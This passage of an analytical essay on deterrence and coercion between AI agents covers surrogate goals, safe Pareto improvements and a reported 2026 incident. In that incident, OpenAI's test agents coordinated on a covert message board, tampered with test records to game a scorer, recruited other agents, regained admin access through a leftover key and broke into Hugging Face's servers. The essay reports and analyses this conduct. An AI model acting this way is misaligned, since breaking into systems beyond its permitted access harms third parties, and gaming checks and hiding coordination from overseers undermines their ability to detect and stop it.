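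That makes the case stronger than most, but other explanations remain. The MILF condemned the September 11 attacks and rejected the Taliban's call for holy war, so it may have given up little by breaking with al-Qaida. Some of the evidence on its foreign ties came from Philippine officials, who changed their account as their political needs changed. The break may also have been incomplete. In 2015, a year after the MILF signed a peace agreement, Philippine police tracked down a Jemaah Islamiah bomb-maker in an area where the MILF was strong, and 44 policemen died in fighting with the MILF and other militants.

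Researchers can also code the same events differently. In 1996, after an Israeli bombing campaign in Lebanon, Hezbollah agreed not to attack targets inside Israel, and Israel agreed not to attack Lebanese civilians. Trager and Zagorcheva treated this as partial deterrence and wrote that it had generally held. *Re-conceptualizing triangular coercion in International Relations* counts Israel's attempts to make Lebanon restrain Hezbollah in the 1990s as a failure. Both judgments can be right, because Hezbollah accepted limits even though Lebanon's government never controlled it. Within months of Trager and Zagorcheva's article, Hezbollah fired thousands of rockets into Israel during the 2006 war.

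The 2006 war is just as hard to classify. It did not make Lebanon's government disarm Hezbollah, which supports Pearlman and Atzili's argument. But Hezbollah's leader, Hassan Nasrallah, said afterwards that he would not have ordered the capture of Israeli soldiers had he known it would lead to such a war, and the border was mostly quiet until October 2023. The threat may therefore have deterred Hezbollah directly, even though it did not get the government to act.

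A host's strength is also hard to measure independently of the result. A researcher who knows that Egypt stopped the attacks after 1956 may be more likely to call its regime strong. United Nations troops also patrolled Egypt's side of the border from 1957 to 1967, which could partly explain the calm. South Asian Voices' *Analyzing Triadic Coercion in South Asia* finds that host strength also mattered in India's dealings with Bhutan and Pakistan, though Pearlman and Atzili caution that the Indian case needs fuller study. Bhutan's army attacked the camps of Indian separatists in 2003. Pakistan's record is more ambiguous because a state that fails to restrain militants may be either unable or unwilling to restrain them.

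These cases can show that threatening an opponent's host or aims sometimes works, and they suggest why. We can't estimate from them how often such threats work, because the cases are few and weren't randomly selected. The finding about weak hosts is probably the one that best applies to AI agents, because a threat against any host can work only if the host is able to do what the coercer demands.

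### Threats to an AI agent's goals

An opponent could set back an agent's goals indirectly, by taking its money or computers, or directly, by damaging what it is trying to achieve. If A runs a hospital's records system, B could threaten to corrupt the records unless A gives up its computing time on the cluster. Spare copies of A would not undo the harm to patients treated using false records.

Threats of this kind could be much more destructive than the dispute behind them, because a threatener has reason to threaten whatever its target most wants to prevent. Baumann's *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* warns that if an AI system has learned to care about what people want, the most effective threat against it might be to kill people. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* lists deliberate harm by powerful agents among the possible causes of suffering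 on an astronomical scale. Both concerns are speculative.

Threats can do this harm because some victims won't give in. Clifton expects that even capable agents could carry out threats because they misjudge each other or make incompatible commitments. Suppose B demands hours worth 10 and threatens harm worth 1,000 to A's principal. If B carries out only 3 percent of such threats, the expected harm is 30 per threat, three times the value of what B demanded.

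### Surrogate goals

Baumann proposes giving the agent an additional goal that draws threats toward something harmless. In his example, an agent comes to care strongly about preventing the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 centimeters across. An opponent can then threaten to make the sphere instead of threatening the agent's life. The agent may still give in and lose resources, but if it refuses, the result is only a useless sphere.

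For A and B, the substitute could be wasted money. A would treat a threat by B to burn 100,000 dollars of B's own money exactly like a threat to spend the same amount corrupting the hospital's records. B's threat would be as effective as before, so L would stay the same for A, but no patient would suffer if B carried it out. Surrogate goals could therefore preserve deterrence between two agents while making failures of deterrence much less harmful.

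*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models can treat the two kinds of threat alike. The researchers wrote 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat and a surrogate threat to burn money, which would cost the threatener the same to carry out. Instructing a model to adopt the surrogate goal worked poorly. Fine-tuning (further training on examples) and a three-step method both worked much better. In the three-step method, the model detects a surrogate threat, rewrites it as the ordinary threat it stands for, and answers the new version without seeing the original.

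The agent should also ignore the surrogate goal when nobody is making a threat. In another 1,216 scenarios, where money might burn for reasons other than a threat, the three-step method changed the models' behavior by about 1 to 5 percentage points, compared with about 9 for fine-tuning.

The experiment used older models, such as GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, which could only give in or refuse. A real agent might respond to a smear campaign with advertising, but it is unclear what the equivalent response to burning money would be. No opponent chose which threat to make, so the experiment does not show whether a threatener would switch to the harmless threat.

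B would switch only if it believed that A cared about burned money. In *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals*, Baumann points out that observers learn what an agent values largely from what it does. If an agent ordinarily spends nothing on its surrogate goal, observers have little reason to believe it has that goal. A could prove that it has the goal by letting B inspect its code, but B would also have to trust that A's hidden copies had the same goal.

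B also has to find the harmless threat, against A's surrogate goal, at least as attractive as the harmful one. If B has already broken into the hospital's system, corrupting the records might use 2 units of its resources, while burning enough money to frighten A would use 10. A may not know this. A could make the harmless threat more attractive by giving in to it more readily, but then A would lose more to extortion. B might also make both threats at once. And if ten agents all protect the same hospital, one threat to its records puts pressure on all ten, while a threat against one agent's surrogate goal may affect only that agent.

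Once A has a surrogate goal, threats target that goal, so A has a reason to drop it. Baumann reports the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's objection that such a goal is therefore unstable. The agent might even adopt a second surrogate goal to protect the first. Baumann thinks a commitment not to change its goals again could solve this, though he admits that it is unclear how to build one.

Surrogate goals are one kind of safe Pareto improvement, an arrangement that makes every outcome of a conflict at least as good for both sides, without anyone having to predict who will win. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) studies versions in which both sides commit to play out their dispute with moves that have no effect in themselves, then act on the result. For example, A and B could agree that if both choose "attack", each pays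 a fine instead of wrecking the other's machines. The fines must preserve the incentives of the original dispute, so that neither side expects to do worse under the new rules.

All these arrangements are harder to use when the damage benefits the attacker. Suppose corrupting the records costs B 10 but brings it customers worth 15 from A's company. B would then gain 5 from the attack whether or not A gave in, and would lose 10 by burning money. A surrogate goal can't deflect an attack that B has reason to carry out anyway. Two agents competing over resource share would often be in this position.

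## What deployed AI agents have shown so far

Agents A and B are imaginary, but real AI agents have already attacked other organizations' computers without anyone telling them to. These incidents offer some evidence on whether current agents could survive a shutdown attempt and whether they hold back when they expect a penalty.

### What a current agent depends on

The core of an AI agent is usually a language model, stored as a very large file of numbers called weights. Chips in a data center use the weights to produce the agent's reasoning and commands, and a separate program carries out the commands and returns the results. The agent also needs accounts or passwords for the systems it uses, and an allotment of computing time.

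Developers of the most advanced models usually keep the weights secret and run the models on computers they own or rent. Such a developer can stop every copy of an agent by shutting down its model, but first it has to notice that something is wrong.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to an unreleased research model. Greenblatt's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) attributes roughly 5 percent of it to another model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

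The agents were taking a hacking test called ExploitGym, in which each had to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden string called a flag. OpenAI had switched off many of the safeguards that its products use. Before the incident, none of its models had solved 198 of the 898 tasks.

OpenAI meant the agents to work separately and without internet access, but it let them install software from a shared internal service called Artifactory. On July 8, an agent stuck on an impossible task used Artifactory to leave a request for help, and other agents found the request. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, investigated with the research group Redwood Research. Their full report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), counts roughly 1,200 agents that used Artifactory as a message board and more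 than 70,000 messages and files there by July 13. About 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

The agents divided the work. One of them sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active, and the agents that accepted them often passed parts on to others. They used commands such as HOLD, VETO and STOP to avoid interfering with each other. On July 10 an agent found working Hugging Face passwords exposed on the internet, and a day later agents were running their own commands on Hugging Face's servers.

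The agents were mainly looking for clues at Hugging Face about how the test's automatic scorer worked, not trying to harm the company. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee, as saying that the agent "wasn’t trying to break things".

### Finding and stopping the agents

Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on July 13, two days after they began running commands there. OpenAI took longer to discover that the agents were its own. According to OpenAI's technical report, it contacted Hugging Face as a customer on July 17 to ask whether the break-in had affected its data. An alert on July 19 led OpenAI to investigate its own agents, and it connected them to the attack the next day, 12 days after the first message on the board.

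Threatening an agent's principal works only if the principal knows what its agent is doing. During those 12 days, no threat against OpenAI could have made it restrain its agents, because it did not know they were attacking anyone. It had missed earlier signs too. A team at OpenAI saw agents leaving each other messages in late May, and on June 27 on-call staff traced suspicious activity to an ExploitGym run but advised that there was no need to stop it.

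OpenAI reported by July 23 that it had shut down all work involving this family of research models and locked the weights. On July 25 it stopped all training and use of the model. On July 29, ten days after the alert, it found and shut down the last version, which it had overlooked even though it had full authority over its own computers.

The agents recovered from one earlier setback. On July 5, OpenAI took Artifactory offline after agents had overloaded it, and rebuilding it erased an earlier message board. Tests resumed on July 7, and by the next day agents had built a new board by a different method. This resembles the fast recovery that supports peace in the models of repeated conflict, except that the agents depended on OpenAI to restart the tests, which it did because the leaders of its security response had not understood what the board was.

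An agent's gains can also outlast the agent. On July 19, agents running on a different OpenAI model found a secret key and code that earlier agents had left in Artifactory, and used them to regain administrator access. If B shut A down, B would also have to find whatever A had left behind for others to use.

None of this made the agents hard to destroy. They had passwords and access to other companies' machines, but their reasoning still came from a model on OpenAI's computers, and OpenAI's account mentions no copy of that model outside the company. Generous and colleagues cite research in which large models showed the potential to replicate themselves without human help, but such a model might still not survive a determined effort to shut it down.

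If A and B were agents of this kind, neither would be invulnerable. B could have A eliminated by giving A's developer convincing evidence of what A had done, and A could do the same to B. In the deterrence inequality, L would be everything A had, though r could be low if the developer was as slow to act as OpenAI was.

OpenAI also slowed its own work after the incident. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for good results, for its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold on August 26. Separately, in July, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) disclosed that the company had paused internal access to another model after seeing new kinds of failure.

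OpenAI called the cost and delay to its research significant. A developer therefore has its own reasons to restrain its agents, although OpenAI acted here after the damage was done and not because a rival had threatened it.

### Openly released models

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can't withdraw them, because anyone who downloaded them can keep running the model. Generous and colleagues wrote in 2025 that open models were not far behind the industry's best and that the United States could not control what foreign developers released. OpenAI expects open models to match the abilities of its July agents soon.

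The weights of a popular open model are about as hard to destroy as any other widely copied file, but someone still has to run them. The largest models need expensive servers, and the few companies that own most of the world's AI compute could refuse to host them. Smaller models are less capable, but they can run on a single ordinary computer, which makes them harder to find.

A download of a model's weights also does not include an agent's memory, money or passwords, so restarting the same model would not by itself bring A back. An agent with open weights, its own money, and backups on machines rented under several names would be much closer to the imaginary A and B than the agents that attacked Hugging Face were.

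### Whether expected penalties made a difference

*Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026) compares 18 incidents involving AI agents with theories of crime. It concludes that classical deterrence, which requires the offender to anticipate a sanction, "has no referent in the record".

Lemieux and Abouzeid included only incidents in which an agent had broken a rule and someone had disclosed it, which limits what this finding can show. Like the data on cyber incidents between states, their sample leaves out cases of successful deterrence, a gap they acknowledge. They also did not compare agents that faced a sanction with matched agents that did not. At most, the record shows that expected sanctions failed to prevent these 18 incidents.

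The Hugging Face transcripts contain something closer to deterrence. Within hours of setting up the message board, agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. They could have submitted these flags at once, but they had read the published paper on ExploitGym and believed the scorer would disqualify any agent that obtained its flag in an unintended way. They used the word "poisoned" for an agent that had already seen its flag, and sometimes warned newcomers not to look at theirs.

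The agents also took more risk when they had less to lose. When an agent with a clean record asked about a new way to fake its test record, others advised it not to try this on its flag yet, since a clean record was more valuable. Recruiters looked for agents with little computing budget left and persuaded them to run experiments that could ruin their own tasks. One recruiter argued that the other agent was already poisoned and so could not lose any score. These cases support the view that punishment is weakest against an agent with little to lose, and suggest that threatening single copies may achieve little if they are willing to fail for the group.

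In the deterrence inequality, disqualification counts as denial because it only makes cheating fail. An agent with an impossible task would score zero whether it gave up or was caught, so it lost nothing by being caught (L was zero). If the attempt itself had no downside for the agent, any chance of fooling the scorer was worth trying. The penalty agents expected stopped them from simply submitting the flag, but they tampered with records instead and then attacked Hugging Face. The scorer OpenAI actually used did not run the check they were trying to evade.

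A reward for stopping could have given these agents something to lose by cheating. Suppose an agent faces an impossible task, gets 1 point if the scorer marks it solved, and has a 20 percent chance of fooling the scorer. Cheating then earns 0.2 points on average, and giving up earns none. If the agent could earn 0.5 points by reporting that the task was impossible, it would do better to stop. OpenAI says it is expanding the training that rewards models for identifying broken tasks or stopping safely.

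Some agents refused to join the attack and gave written reasons about ethics and the limits of their task. But of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90 percent soon took part. Greenblatt reports that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive people, which may mean that they gave little thought to punishment by humans. All of this relies on the agents' written reasoning, which may not reflect what determined their choices.

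The research model eventually suffered a severe consequence when OpenAI deactivated it, encrypted it and restricted researchers' access to it. An account of this may appear in later models' training data. In the LessWrong discussion of METR's report, *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior*, one reader worried that later models would learn not to get caught. It is unclear whether the example would make them more careful, more secretive or neither.

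### Conflict between agents of different owners

None of the 18 incidents that Lemieux and Abouzeid studied is a fight between agents of rival owners. The nearest market example comes from economic experiments rather than a real market. In those experiments, pricing agents kept prices above the competitive level without any agreement, which is closer to cooperation than to conflict.

During the attack on Hugging Face, two of OpenAI's own agents had a small dispute over a shared resource. One complained on the message board that the other's constant traffic from hijacked Hugging Face machines was blocking its queue, and that the other agent had ignored requests to pause. The message contained no threat. OpenAI says that at other points, some agents took destructive action to stop others from transferring private data.

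Agents of rival companies may have clashed without anyone reporting it. A company that blocks an intruding agent may never learn who owns it, and a company that does know may prefer to keep quiet. METR has also documented dozens of incidents beyond these 18 across the major AI companies and wants developers to log them systematically, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

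Much of the evidence comes from the developers. Even in METR's investigation, OpenAI set the dates covered and could remove unpublished information, though the investigators state that the report notes every removal that was important to their conclusions. They spent six days at OpenAI, could not run the research model, and relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, to read the transcripts. Their agreement with OpenAI also excluded whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances.

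The test was unusual, since it told agents to hack and gave many of them tasks they could not complete. OpenAI later found that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with ChatGPT's normal instructions and software. OpenAI measured this itself, but the result suggests that the agents' behavior in July is a poor guide to how often agents in ordinary use would attack anyone.

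Hugging Face responded to the attack by cutting off access, and the published accounts describe no attempt to hurt the agents in return. The incident therefore doesn't show whether the agents would have attacked a target that could retaliate.
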